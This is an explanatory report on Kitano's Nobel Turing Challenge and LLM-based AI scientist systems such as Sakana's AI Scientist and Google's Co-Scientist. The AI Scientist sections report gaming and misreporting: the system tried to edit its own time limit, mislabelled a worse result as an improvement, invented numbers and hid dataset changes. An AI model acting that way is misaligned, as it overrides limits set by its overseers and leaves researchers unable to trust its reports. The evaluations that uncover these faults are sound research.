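# Kitano's Nobel Turing Challenge and the AI scientist systems built on language models

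## What the Nobel Turing Challenge asks for and how success would be judged

The goal of the Nobel Turing Challenge is to build, by 2050, artificial intelligence (AI) systems that carry out scientific research on their own and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. It was proposed by Hiroaki Kitano, a systems biologist who heads Sony Computer Science Laboratories and founded the robot-football contest RoboCup. He started it with Ross King, who builds automated laboratories and works at the University of Cambridge, and Yolanda Gil, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California. Since 2024, several groups have released systems that take on large parts of a research project, including The AI Scientist from Sakana AI in Tokyo, Co-Scientist from Google and Robin from FutureHouse in San Francisco. How close any of them comes to the goal depends on how the goal is worded, which has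 changed over the years.

All three systems are built on large language models (LLMs). Developers train an LLM to continue text, but it can also write code, use software tools and follow instructions. An agent is an LLM run in a loop in which it plans, uses a tool, reads the output and decides what to do next. A closed loop is a research cycle in which a machine chooses an experiment, runs it, reads the result and chooses the next one without a person in between. An agent that reads papers and passes its suggestions to a human laboratory has not closed the loop, and some machines closed it years before LLMs existed. The term "AI scientist", in lower case, covers any system meant to carry out the whole process from question to tested conclusion.

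### From a biomedical goal to a named challenge

Kitano (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond*, asked for an AI system that could make major discoveries in the biomedical sciences, at or above the level of the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. He concluded that discovery was still a "cottage industry", and his reasons for wanting such a system mostly concerned the limits of biologists. More than a million papers appear each year, so nobody can read them all, and the papers leave out details. For example, a sentence he took from a yeast study describes a protein that exports a certain complex from the cell nucleus, but omits where the complex goes and whether every form of it goes there. Readers fill the gap from what they already know. Reports that disagree with the majority are also hard to judge, since some are mistakes and some are the first sign of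 something important.

Press accounts often date the Nobel Turing Challenge to that 2016 magazine article. Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, a Nature feature from October 2025, says Kitano named the challenge in 2016. Semafor's *AI may soon make Nobel-level discovery, scientists predict* (2025) gives the same year and says the challenge exists "to offer a prize". Kitano's papers support neither account. The magazine article doesn't use the name and mentions 2050 only as RoboCup's deadline, and Kitano offers no award. He did set 2050 as the deadline for the science goal in March 2016, but in a Japanese article that he later attached to his contribution to Kitano, Kobayashi and colleagues' *Proposals from Visionary Council*, a set of proposals for the Japanese government's Moonshot research programme.

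In that undated contribution, the name refers to a harder version of the goal, in which the AI wins the prize and nobody finds out that the discoverer was a machine. In 2020 Gil, Kitano and King chaired a workshop at the Alan Turing Institute in London that formulated an "AI Scientist Grand Challenge", according to a talk abstract on APAN Community. WASP (2024), a Swedish AI research programme that hosted a later meeting, lists the London event as the first Nobel-Turing workshop. The seminar notice in Supercomputing Frontiers Europe's *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2020) shows that Kitano was lecturing under the present name by November 2020. Kitano (2021), in *Nobel Turing Challenge*, then gave the name to the whole goal and presented this as the difference between the new paper and the old one. The goal and its deadline therefore date from 2016, but the challenge was not formally named until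 2021.

### The mission statement and its two requirements

The 2021 mission is to develop AI scientists "capable of autonomously carrying out research to make major scientific discoveries" and to win a Nobel Prize by 2050. Kitano divides this into two requirements. The machine must make discoveries at scale through highly autonomous research. It must also choose strategically what to study and be able to explain, in publications and by other means, the value of a discovery, the methods and reasoning behind it, and its uses and social implications. A system that tested a million hypotheses from a list written by people would fail the second requirement, however well it met the first.

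The phrase "highly autonomously" leaves room for human involvement. Kitano doubts that complete autonomy is achievable, because the intentions of the machine's owner will influence how it runs, and his design allows human experts to serve as components of the system. The organisers' wording after the London workshop is looser still. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *AI Development for Scientific Discovery* (2020), which announces a talk by Ayodeji Coker of the US Office of Naval Research Global, says that the AI scientists may make Nobel-quality discoveries on their own or in collaboration with human and machine colleagues. A good research partner could qualify under that wording but probably not under the 2021 mission statement, and much of the later argument over particular systems depends on this difference.

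Kitano wants a continuous flow of discoveries, not just one, because his underlying aim is to work out what scientific discovery consists of and rebuild it as a process that scales. A single success might be due entirely to luck or an unusually convenient problem. Some of the machines' discoveries must reach the level of the prize, but he does not require machines to make all major discoveries or find everything there is to find.

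The prize is a symbol for that level. In the Moonshot document, Kitano and colleagues explain that they chose it because a target of "AI which makes scientific discoveries" would not specify how good the discoveries had to be, whereas everybody has some idea of what a Nobel Prize is for.

### The Feigenbaum Test and the confused committee

The other half of the name comes from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In 2003 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum proposed a version in which the judge is an expert in some field and the machine has to match one of that field's leading practitioners. This requires more than a discovery, because the judge would soon identify a machine that produced a correct result but could not discuss it.

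The Feigenbaum Test fits poorly with the rest of the programme. In 2016 Kitano contrasted his kind of grand challenge with the Turing test, because he wanted superhuman capability and the Turing test measures resemblance to people. In 2021 he still hoped for an "alternative form of scientific discovery", and left open whether the machine would pass for a top scientist or make discoveries in a way no human does. A machine that worked in such a non-human way could satisfy his purpose and still fail the Feigenbaum Test.

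Yet Kitano's practical test of success is whether an AI scientist could be mistaken for a human one. He recalls Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, whose work people took seriously although nobody had met its author. A developer could give an AI scientist a similar persona, with a researcher's identification number. The challenge, he writes, will be practically achieved when someone has to alert the Nobel committee to possible confusion over who, or what, a potential recipient is. Such an alert would be good evidence of the work's quality but poor evidence of the system's autonomy, because the same confusion could arise if the developer had supplied the main idea and put the machine's name on it.

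### Testing every hypothesis instead of the promising ones

Human scientists look for discoveries that will matter, which Kitano calls the value-driven approach. He wants the machine to maximise its chance of making any discovery, whatever its significance, by generating and testing as many hypotheses as it can. In his plan, important discoveries would turn up among the rest.

In 2016 Kitano answered the usual objection that science depends on asking the right question by arguing that this is so because resources are scarce. Careers are short, budgets are limited and rivals are quick, so a scientist can pursue few questions that lead nowhere. When testing is cheap and fast, such questions waste less time and money, and the choice of question matters less. People are poorly suited to rapid testing. In *When robots become researchers*, an account from OIST, the Okinawa institute where he is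 a professor, Kitano estimates that a person can do perhaps ten or twenty high-precision analyses a day, and imagines a machine doing a thousand a day for three years.

His second argument concerns what he calls the horizon problem. If a major discovery depends on three earlier findings that each look unimportant, a search guided by expected importance will abandon the path at the first one and miss the discovery. Conducting polymers are one of his examples of how much can lie outside the usual range. An intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory mistakenly used far too high a concentration of a chemical, a thin film formed, and the work that followed led to a Nobel Prize. Kitano interprets the accident as a random search step beyond the conditions anyone would have chosen.

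Kitano relies on games as a precedent. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by brute force, although early AI researchers had widely believed that brute force could never master chess and that programs would need clever rules of thumb. In Go, the first AlphaGo learned from records of human games and explored moves close to human play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves, used no human games and became stronger. Kitano takes this as a sign of what a search can find when it does not start from human habits.

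He concedes three differences between games and science:

- The space of hypotheses is open-ended and possibly infinite. Go has something like 10¹⁷⁰ positions, which is enormous but finite.
- A game position has an exact description. Scientific knowledge and data are often vague or wrong.
- Evaluating a hypothesis usually takes an experiment, which costs time and money.

Kitano thinks all three are manageable. He would start with hypotheses of one restricted form, about which molecular mechanism lies behind a given biological process, and keep competing versions of the knowledge base where the literature conflicts. To address the cost of experiments, he looks to robotics, and cites an analysis of 1,628 papers in which commercially available robots could have automated 86–89% of the protocols. Another of his examples supports him less than it seems to, because it avoided an exhaustive search.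 A robotic system found good conditions for growing retinal cells among 200 million possible combinations by using Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses earlier results to decide which few conditions are worth testing. Kitano grants that an AI scientist will have limited resources and that how to sample the space is an open research problem.

His fellow organiser puts the choice of experiment at the centre. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, writes the ideal strategy as a recurrence. Let H be the hypotheses still in play and their probabilities, c(e) the cost of an experiment e, and P(o | e, H) the probability that it has outcome o. The lowest expected cost of settling the matter is then

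V(H) = min over e of [ c(e) + Σ over o of P(o | e, H) · V(H after e and o) ]

with V equal to zero once no hypotheses remain that anyone needs to tell apart. Put simply, the machine should pick the experiment for which the price of running it, plus the expected price of everything still to do afterwards, is lowest. Nobody can compute this exactly for problems of realistic size, so working systems approximate it, for example by choosing whichever experiment should yield the most information.

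The two views are partly compatible. King's formula ranks experiments for testing hypotheses that have already been proposed, and Kitano is mainly concerned with which hypotheses get proposed. But King also wants the machine to weigh the expected importance of the knowledge it would gain, a criterion Kitano hopes to do without. King's position looks stronger as long as experiments are expensive, since Kitano himself argued in 2016 that the choice of question matters less when time and resources are abundant.

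### Adam and Eve: automated or autonomous?

King's own machines show why the word "autonomous" is problematic. Adam searched for the genes in baker's yeast that encode "orphan" enzymes, meaning enzymes not yet matched to a gene. It represented background knowledge and competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose experiments to distinguish between the hypotheses, ran those experiments with laboratory robots, interpreted the data and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Eve applied a similar cycle to early drug discovery, screening compounds and using the results to select the next ones to test.

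King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Kitano calls both machines highly automated but not autonomous, because people had designed the problem and the process in detail. They agree that Adam ran the full cycle of hypothesis, experiment and interpretation, on a question that it had not chosen and could not change. They disagree about whether running the cycle within that limit counts as autonomy.

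### King's levels and criteria

Kitano gives no scoring rule. King proposed one in August 2026, beginning with a scale of autonomy that measures how much people intervene.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Performs the calculations or searches that someone requests | Everything else |
| 1: task | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing a data set | Define the task, supply the inputs, interpret the result |
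| 2: workflow | Joins several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Select, approve and pass on information repeatedly |
| 3: closed loop | Selects and runs experiments and updates a model within a fixed question | Set the objective, the permitted actions and the limits |
| 4: research programme | Forms subsidiary questions, tests hypotheses and reports conclusions within a broad domain | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
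| 5: open-ended | Identifies important problems and creates new concepts and methods | Stay out of the discovery process |

Adam and Eve fit level 3. Kitano requires the machine to choose its topics strategically, which points to at least level 4 and arguably level 5. The scale does not measure the quality of the science, so a level 3 system may make an important discovery and a level 5 system may produce nonsense. King also wants assessors to base the level on the interventions they observe, weighted by importance, so that supplying the decisive insight counts for far more than replacing a bottle of reagent.

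Autonomy is one of nine criteria. For correctness, King asks for an independent experiment, observation or proof, and he does not accept review by another language model as sufficient. Novelty requires a thorough search of earlier work, and autonomy requires a complete log of who did what. Generality requires good performance in new domains and on new instruments, efficiency requires a comparison of the whole research cycle with human and algorithmic baselines, and reproducibility requires replication at other sites and by other methods. The test of explanation is unusually strict because it requires a controlled study of whether people do better after learning from the machine. Safety is judged by adversarial tests and audits, and significance by independent experts and by how the result fares in later science.

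To meet the challenge, a system would have to contribute the decisive idea itself, with a high and documented level of autonomy. The discovery would also have to be prospective, meaning that the question was open when the system began and that someone recorded the question, the available information, the system's configuration and the human contributions before anyone knew the answer. Rediscovering a known law is weaker evidence because the answer may be in the training data. Other researchers would then have to replicate or verify the result independently, and the system would have to make such discoveries on more than one problem.

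These conditions are much easier to apply than a test of whether a committee can tell an AI from a human scientist, but they leave room for dispute. King does not specify which level counts as high or how many problems are enough, and he reports the nine criteria separately because a single score would hide the trade-offs. He also has an interest in the outcome, since he built Adam and Eve and is an organiser who considers progress ahead of schedule.

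Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, said in the Nature feature in Scientific American that he looks for discoveries that are useful, have rich impact and lead to further scientific understanding. The third criterion is hard to assess soon after a discovery. According to the same feature, only living people, organisations and institutions are eligible for the prize. An openly declared AI scientist therefore cannot receive it today, whatever it discovers, so King asks for work of comparable importance rather than the prize itself.

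King's log of contributions is the most useful part of his scheme for comparing systems as different as a paper-writing program and a drug-discovery agent. Five questions capture most of it, and Adam shows how they work:

1. Who chose the problem? Adam's designers did, when they set it to work on yeast genetics.
2. Who supplied the decisive idea? Adam generated the hypotheses, using background knowledge and a logical language that people had given it.
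3. Who ran the experiment? Adam did, with its laboratory robots.
4. Who interpreted the result? Adam did, by revising the probabilities of its hypotheses.
5. What checked the result? Physical experiments on yeast, which could have gone against the hypothesis.

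## The AI Scientist: automating machine-learning research

Sakana AI built The AI Scientist for machine learning, where an experiment is usually a computer program and doesn't require the yeast, robots and laboratory that Adam needed. The system comes up with an idea, writes and runs the code to test it, writes a paper about the results and then reviews the paper. Sakana developed it with academic researchers in Canada and Britain. The company released the first version in August 2024 and the second in April 2025, and described both in Nature in March 2026.

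### The 2024 version

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, started every run from a template written by people. A template is a small working program that trains a standard model, together with plotting code and a blank paper layout. The team prepared three, on diffusion models (which generate data by removing noise), small language models, and "grokking", where a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. The template therefore fixed the research area, the starting code and the data. People also supplied one or two example ideas, such as changing the learning rate. The system then worked through five steps:

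1. **Ideas.** An LLM adds to a growing list of ideas, with the earlier ones in view. Each idea comes with an experimental plan and the LLM's own ratings for interest, novelty and feasibility.
2. **Novelty check.** The LLM searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and discards ideas that look too close to published work.
3. **Experiments.** Aider, an LLM-based coding assistant, edits the template and runs it. After a crash or a time-out, it receives the error and tries again, up to four times. It takes notes on each result before planning the next experiment, and can run up to five.
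4. **Paper.** Aider fills in the layout section by section from the notes and plots. The system then searches for references, trims repetition and fixes formatting errors.
5. **Review.** An automated reviewer, which is another LLM agent, reads the text and scores it under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It also recommends acceptance or rejection.

The design sends the reviews back to step 1 so that later ideas can build on earlier papers. In the reported runs, the team skipped this feedback to save time, so the system produced a batch of separate papers rather than a research programme.

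With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four LLMs tested, the system generated 154 ideas across the three templates (including the examples). It classified 146 as novel and turned 83 into complete papers. Each paper cost about $10–15, mostly in LLM fees. The automated reviewer gave these papers average scores between 3.4 and 4.1, depending on the template, whereas accepted NeurIPS papers average about 6.

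Lu and colleagues closely examined one paper that the AI Scientist produced. It proposed splitting a diffusion model into two branches, one for overall shape and one for detail, which reduced the error by 12.8% on one dataset. On another dataset the error rose from 0.090 to 0.093, but the paper reported this as a "3.3% improvement". The paper also named the wrong hardware, as the system had no way of knowing which hardware had been used. A coding mistake left the detail branch without its intended enlarged input, and the automated review only partly identified this error. The developers compared the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not understand why it works.

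On 500 papers submitted in 2022 to ICLR, another leading conference, the reviewer predicted the real decisions with a balanced accuracy of 65%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so guessing scores 50%. The human figure was 66%, but it came from a different set of papers, in a NeurIPS experiment where two committees independently judged the same submissions. "Near-human" here means that the reviewer predicts a conference's decision about as well as a second committee would, and two committees often disagree.

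### Version 2 and its tree search

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) removed the templates in *The AI Scientist-v2*. It starts from a broad topic, searches the literature while forming ideas, and writes its experimental code from scratch, usually with public datasets. A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, checks the figures.

The first version had built each experiment on the one immediately before it, which the developers found short-sighted. Version 2 keeps a tree of attempts and can return to any of them. Each node of the tree holds a plan, a program, its results and any errors. The search passes through four stages: a basic prototype, tuning of the settings, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove parts of a method to see which ones matter. Within each stage it works as follows:

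1. Begin with the best node from the previous stage. In the first stage, write several first drafts in parallel.
2. Choose several nodes to extend. With a fixed probability, pick one marked "buggy". Otherwise pick the working node that an LLM rates highest on its results, training behaviour and plots.
3. For each chosen node, have an LLM write a child node that either repairs the bug or improves the experiment.
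4. Run the children in parallel. Mark a child buggy if its program crashes or the vision-language model finds fault with its plots.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the stage is complete. The first stage needs a working prototype, the second needs stable training on at least two datasets, and the last two run until the computing budget is spent.
6. Have an LLM select the best node, repeat that experiment with different random seeds to measure the variation, and pass the node on.

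Producing a whole paper takes from several hours to about 15 hours. Like the search Kitano has in mind, the procedure can tolerate many failures, but it explores different ways of carrying out one idea rather than testing a large space of hypotheses.

### The workshop test

Sakana then submitted the system's papers for human review at "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR 2025 workshop that welcomes negative results and studies of where deep learning falls short. The conference leadership and the workshop's organisers agreed to the experiment, and a university ethics board approved it.

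The fuller account by Yamada and colleagues describes more human selection than Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), which says that people "merely" supplied the broad topic and picked three papers. The team gave the system the workshop's theme and received about twenty ideas, then asked for applications in fields such as agriculture and finance and received about twenty more. They chose three of these ideas. The system ran each one several times with different random seeds, and the team read the resulting manuscripts and submitted the best one for each idea. Nobody edited the code, the results or the text.

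The three papers joined a pool of 43 submissions. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers. Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment* lists the scores:

| Paper | Reviewers' scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A training penalty meant to help networks combine known parts in new ways | 6, 7, 6 | 6.33 |
| Problems in detecting crop pests with deep learning | 3, 7, 4 | 4.67 |
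| How mislabelled data affects a model's confidence | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |

The first paper ranked in about the top 45% of submissions and passed the average acceptance threshold. Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand, because researchers had not yet settled whether AI-generated papers belong in the scientific record. It therefore never went through the final stage of review, where the organisers could still have rejected it, but they told the team they would very probably have accepted it. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% for the main ICLR conference. The developers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

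The successful paper reported a negative result. The system had proposed penalising a network for large changes between its internal representations of successive symbols, to help it handle new arithmetic expressions, but the penalty brought no improvement. When the team inspected the code, they found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, a serious flaw in a study of how well networks cope with new examples. Neither of the two reviews they published mentions the overlap. Misled by the paper's unclear wording, the reviewer who gave it a 7 praised the idea of applying the penalty to the network's "hidden" states, but the code applied it to the input representations.

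Yamada and colleagues defend their selection by comparing it to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They argue that without it the same papers would still have existed, among others and at greater total cost. This is a fair answer to the charge that people wrote the science, but it leaves the success rate unknown. The team say they set out to learn whether the system could produce at least one passing paper, not how often it would do so.

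### What the Nature paper adds

In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) cover both versions of the system and the workshop test, and measure how the generated papers improve. They ran the system with LLMs released between 2023 and 2025 and scored the results with an updated automated reviewer. Papers from newer models scored higher, and release date accounted for about half of the variation. Scores also rose when the tree search could use more nodes, though in that test they stayed roughly between 3 and 4 on a ten-point scale. The automated reviewer rated the average paper from the newest models tried as close to borderline for a workshop.

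The first trend depends entirely on the reviewer, so Sakana AI overstates it by calling it a "scaling law" of science. The updated reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 69% on older conference papers and 66% on papers from 2025, which its underlying model could not have seen in training. The second figure equals the human one, but the reviewer is more lenient. It accepted about 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human committees. Such a lenient reviewer can still rank papers usefully, but its acceptance of a paper is weak evidence that the paper is good.

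It also sees only the finished paper. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), which describes a similar system, points out that such a reviewer could not tell if every ablation in a paper had been made up. The rising scores could therefore reflect better science, better writing or both.

In an editorial reprinted in The Point's *AI scientists are changing research institutions* (2026), Nature's editors say they published the work for how it was done, not for its machine-made discovery, which they describe as perhaps "unusually underwhelming".

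### Independent evaluations

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested version 1, running on GPT-4o. They asked it to reduce the energy used by recommender systems, which suggest films or products. They wrote a template around a simple algorithm and one set of film ratings, supplied two ideas and let the system generate ten more.

Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors that the system could not fix. The other seven produced papers, of which four contained wrong or invented numbers and four had structural faults such as missing figures or a placeholder reading "Conclusions Here". The novelty check passed all twelve ideas, including well-known techniques and one of the evaluators' suggestions, which existing papers already covered under the same name. The system was supposed to test that suggestion with four values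 of a setting but used the same value throughout.

The automated reviewer did little better. Beel and colleagues gave it ten human-written papers, of which a venue had accepted five and rejected five. The reviewer rejected nine and recommended one, which the venue had rejected. Ten papers are too few to overturn a test on 500, but the result is a reason to be cautious about relying on the reviewer outside the conditions in which its developers tuned it.

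The evaluators still called the system a significant leap forward. The seven papers cost $42 in total and took about 25 hours of human work, or 3.5 hours each, excluding installation. The evaluators compared the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. Their study covers one topic, one dataset and one template, so its failure rates may not hold elsewhere, and they don't measure how version 2 performs.

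In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined version 2 and one other system. They invented a task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that it could not have been in the systems' training data. They then varied one condition at a time to look for specific kinds of bad practice. Neither system trained on the test data. Both sometimes created their own datasets or used only part of the data provided, without disclosing this in the papers they wrote. Both also chose which experiments to report partly by their test results, even when the results on other data were weak. This makes a method look better than it is, just as a student looks better by sitting an exam ten times and reporting only the best mark.

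Such faults are hard to find in a finished paper. Luo and colleagues built an LLM auditor that detected them with 51% accuracy from the paper alone, close to guessing, and with 74% accuracy when it also had the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports later figures of 53.7% and 81.5% for the same work.

The developers had already conceded much of this. In 2024 Lu and colleagues listed wrong implementations, unfair comparisons and occasional invented results among the system's faults, and advised readers to treat its papers as hints rather than take them at face value. They also reported that when experiments ran over the time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the limit instead of speeding up its code. Yamada and colleagues cite Beel's study as an independent evaluation, and version 2 drops the template that the study had criticised for limiting autonomy.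 The developers also argue that better LLMs will remove many of the faults.

Evidence in *Beyond fabrication* (2026) partly supports them. The paper analyses how a benchmark's official judge graded papers by nine newer research agents. On checks of whether the paper matched the code, six agents failed 56–84% of the time, two failed 16% and 28% of the time, and the best never failed, so the mismatch is avoidable.

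### How much the system did, and what the workshop result is worth

The five questions illustrated with Adam can also be applied to The AI Scientist. The answers below are this report's own assessment of the evidence, not findings by Sakana or its evaluators.

| Question | 2024 version | Workshop paper, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | People set the area with a template, and the system chose a question within it | People gave a theme and picked from the system's ideas |
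| Who supplied the decisive idea? | The system, starting from human code and examples | The system |
| Who ran the experiment? | The system | The system |
| Who interpreted the result? | The system, with errors | The system, with errors |
| What checked the result? | Running the code, then an LLM reviewer | The team's inspection, then human reviewers |

The system did more of the work than one might infer from the sceptics' failure counts. People contributed mainly by setting the topic and deciding which outputs deserved attention. Choosing the outputs was a substantial contribution, because recognising a good result among many poor ones is a large part of scientific judgement. According to the Nature paper by Lu and colleagues, the team also selected papers partly on whether the code correctly implemented the idea, so people did some of the checking that an autonomous scientist would have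 to do.

Machine learning suits such a system unusually well. Its experiments are written as code, which LLMs are good at producing. They run in minutes or hours, a failure returns an error message that the system can act on, and much of the data is free to download. This almost eliminates the cost of experiments, which Kitano counted among the main differences between science and games. The Nature paper suggests extending the method to fields with automated laboratories, but the developers have demonstrated it only in computational experiments.

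The same convenience removes a safeguard. The result of a yeast experiment can contradict a hypothesis regardless of what the experimenter hopes to find. The AI Scientist writes the program that produces the result and often the program that generates the test data, so one mistake can corrupt both, as happened when the training and test examples overlapped.

Passing the workshop's review is weak evidence of an important discovery. At an acceptance rate of 70%, three average submissions would have about a 97% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.3³, if the decisions are independent), and on average about two would be accepted. Sakana submitted the best three of a larger number of papers, and one was accepted. Workshop reviewers also judge whether a preliminary result is worth discussing, a much lower standard than whether it is correct and will change a field. King's criteria would require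 an independent check of the result and evidence of its effect on later science.

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) reports that a paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology, passed review at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, and ranked in the top 8.2% of submissions. It calls the paper fully AI-generated, but Luo and colleagues note that human experts must approve Zochi's work at three points. Acceptance at a stricter venue like ACL is better evidence that a paper is good, but it doesn't show who made the decisive choices or whether the result will hold up.

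## Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's agents: machine hypotheses tested in human laboratories

Google and FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, have tried their systems mainly on biomedical problems, where testing an idea usually means treating living cells and observing the effect. Such experiments restore a physical check that The AI Scientist lacked, but they also make the systems depend on people, who did the laboratory work in all the biomedical studies described here. Nature published the main papers on Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin on the same day in May 2026. According to Nature Asia, both teams stress that a scientist would always be involved.

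### From a research goal to a ranked list

Google announced its system in February 2025 as the "AI co-scientist". (Coscientist, without the hyphen, is an older chemistry system from Carnegie Mellon University.) As Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, a run begins when a scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language. The goal can be a single sentence or come with hundreds of papers, and it can include limits such as the techniques a laboratory has available. A Supervisor agent turns it into criteria for judging hypotheses and divides the computing time among six other agents:

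1. **Generation** searches the literature and writes the first hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between experts.
2. **Reflection** acts as a peer reviewer. It quickly discards weak ideas, checks the rest against published work, and breaks a hypothesis into its assumptions to test each one separately.
3. **Ranking** compares hypotheses in pairs and gives each a rating.
4. **Proximity** groups similar hypotheses, which helps to remove duplicates and match close rivals.
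5. **Evolution** combines, simplifies or rewrites the leading hypotheses. Each rewrite enters as a new competitor and the original stays in, so a bad revision cannot displace a good idea.
6. **Meta-review** summarises the criticisms that keep recurring and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round. At the end it writes an overview for the scientist.

In the published study, all the agents ran on the Gemini 2.0 family of LLMs, each with different instructions. The scientist can revise the goal during the run, review hypotheses, and add their own. They then choose which hypotheses to test from the ranked list.

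The reviews depend heavily on access to a search engine. When the team gave Reflection ideas that others had already published, it scored their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it.

### What the tournament measures

The Ranking agent uses the Elo system, which was developed for chess. Each player has a rating R, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected score of player A against player B:

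E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

After the match, A's rating changes according to how far the result differed from that expectation:

new R(A) = R(A) + K × (S − E(A))

S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how quickly ratings change. Co-Scientist gives each new hypothesis a rating of 1,200. The values 400 and K = 32 used below are common in chess and are only illustrative.

Suppose a new hypothesis rated 1,200 is compared with one rated 1,400. Its expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. If it wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), about 24 points, and rises to 1,224, while its opponent falls to 1,376. If it loses, it drops only about 8 points, because its expected score was low.

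Co-Scientist rates hypotheses with the Elo system used in chess, but instead of the result of a game, it uses an LLM's judgment of which of two hypotheses is better. If both rank highly, the LLM decides after a simulated debate. The rating estimates how often that LLM will prefer one hypothesis to the others in the pool, so one will come first even if all of them are false.

Co-Scientist's headline result is based on ratings from its own tournament. Across 203 research goals, these ratings rose as the system computed for longer, and on 15 difficult goals set by biomedical experts, its hypotheses were eventually rated above the experts' own best guesses.

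The outside checks are weaker. Experts ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 of those goals, from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, but random ordering would give 2.5. Gottweis and colleagues say the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions. They also tested the Reflection agent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions with known answers. With search, its scores would place a correct answer above an incorrect one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

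### Leukaemia drugs and liver fibrosis

The first laboratory test involved drug repurposing, or finding new uses for existing drugs. The team restricted Co-Scientist to 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer. For acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer, oncologists read the 30 top-ranked suggestions and chose five. The researchers tested these on four AML cell lines, with a non-leukaemic line, TK6, as a control. They measured each drug's IC50, the concentration that produces half its maximum inhibition, so a lower IC50 means a more potent drug.

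Three of the five drugs inhibited the cells. Binimetinib, an approved melanoma drug, had an IC50 as low as 2 nanomolar (nM) in every AML line except one, and a much higher IC50 in the control. It had already been tested for AML in a clinical trial, which found limited benefit in patients whose disease had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist instead suggested giving it to patients who had not yet been treated.

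The team then asked for candidates without any earlier preclinical evidence in AML, and gave the system no expert feedback. Experts again chose what to test, and one of their three choices, KIRA6, worked:

| Cell line | IC50 of KIRA6 |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (AML) | 10 nM |
| NOMO-1 (AML) | 144 nM |
| TK6 (control) | 180 nM |
| HL-60 (AML) | 870 nM |
| MOLM-13 (AML) | 1,750 nM |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference in sensitivity between KG-1a and the control, which suggests that a dose might kill some leukaemia cells and spare normal ones. However, two of the four AML lines were less sensitive than the control. In tests of seven drug combinations, the drugs mostly reinforced one another in MOLM-13 cells, but some worked against each other in KG-1a cells.

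Writing the goal for the study of combinations took an expert less than an hour, and choosing candidates from the output took about three hours, though both decisions were important. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) proposes a suitably limited claim for such results: the system generated candidates "that received in vitro support in expert-guided settings". Many drugs that work in vitro, in cells outside the body, fail in patients. A success rate of three in five or one in three is also hard to interpret without knowing how often drugs picked by oncologists alone would inhibit the same cells.

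The liver study does include such a comparison. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) grew tiny liver-like tissues from human stem cells and added TGFβ, a protein that causes scarring (fibrosis). They asked Co-Scientist about the role of epigenomic changes, which alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence. It suggested blocking HDAC, BRD4 and DNMT1. One of the researchers chose two other targets from the literature.

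Drugs against HDAC and BRD4 reduced the scarring at doses that were not toxic to the tissue. The DNMT1 drug did not reduce it and was toxic. Two of the AI's three choices therefore worked and neither of the researcher's two did, but with only five targets and one researcher, the difference could easily be due to chance. The most promising drug was vorinostat, an HDAC inhibitor that US regulators have already approved for cancer. The paper reports that vorinostat reduced TGFβ-induced changes to the packaging of DNA by 91%, which is easy to mistake for a 91% reduction in scarring.

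### The gene-transfer hypothesis

For the third test, researchers at Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist a question whose answer they had found but not yet published. They study cf-PICIs, pieces of mobile DNA that can carry genes for antibiotic resistance between bacteria. A cf-PICI can build its own protein shell, but it needs a tail from a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) to inject its DNA into a new cell. The researchers asked how the same cf-PICIs came to be in many bacterial species. After two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of many phages, which widens the range of bacteria they can enter. The researchers' experiments had shown the same thing.

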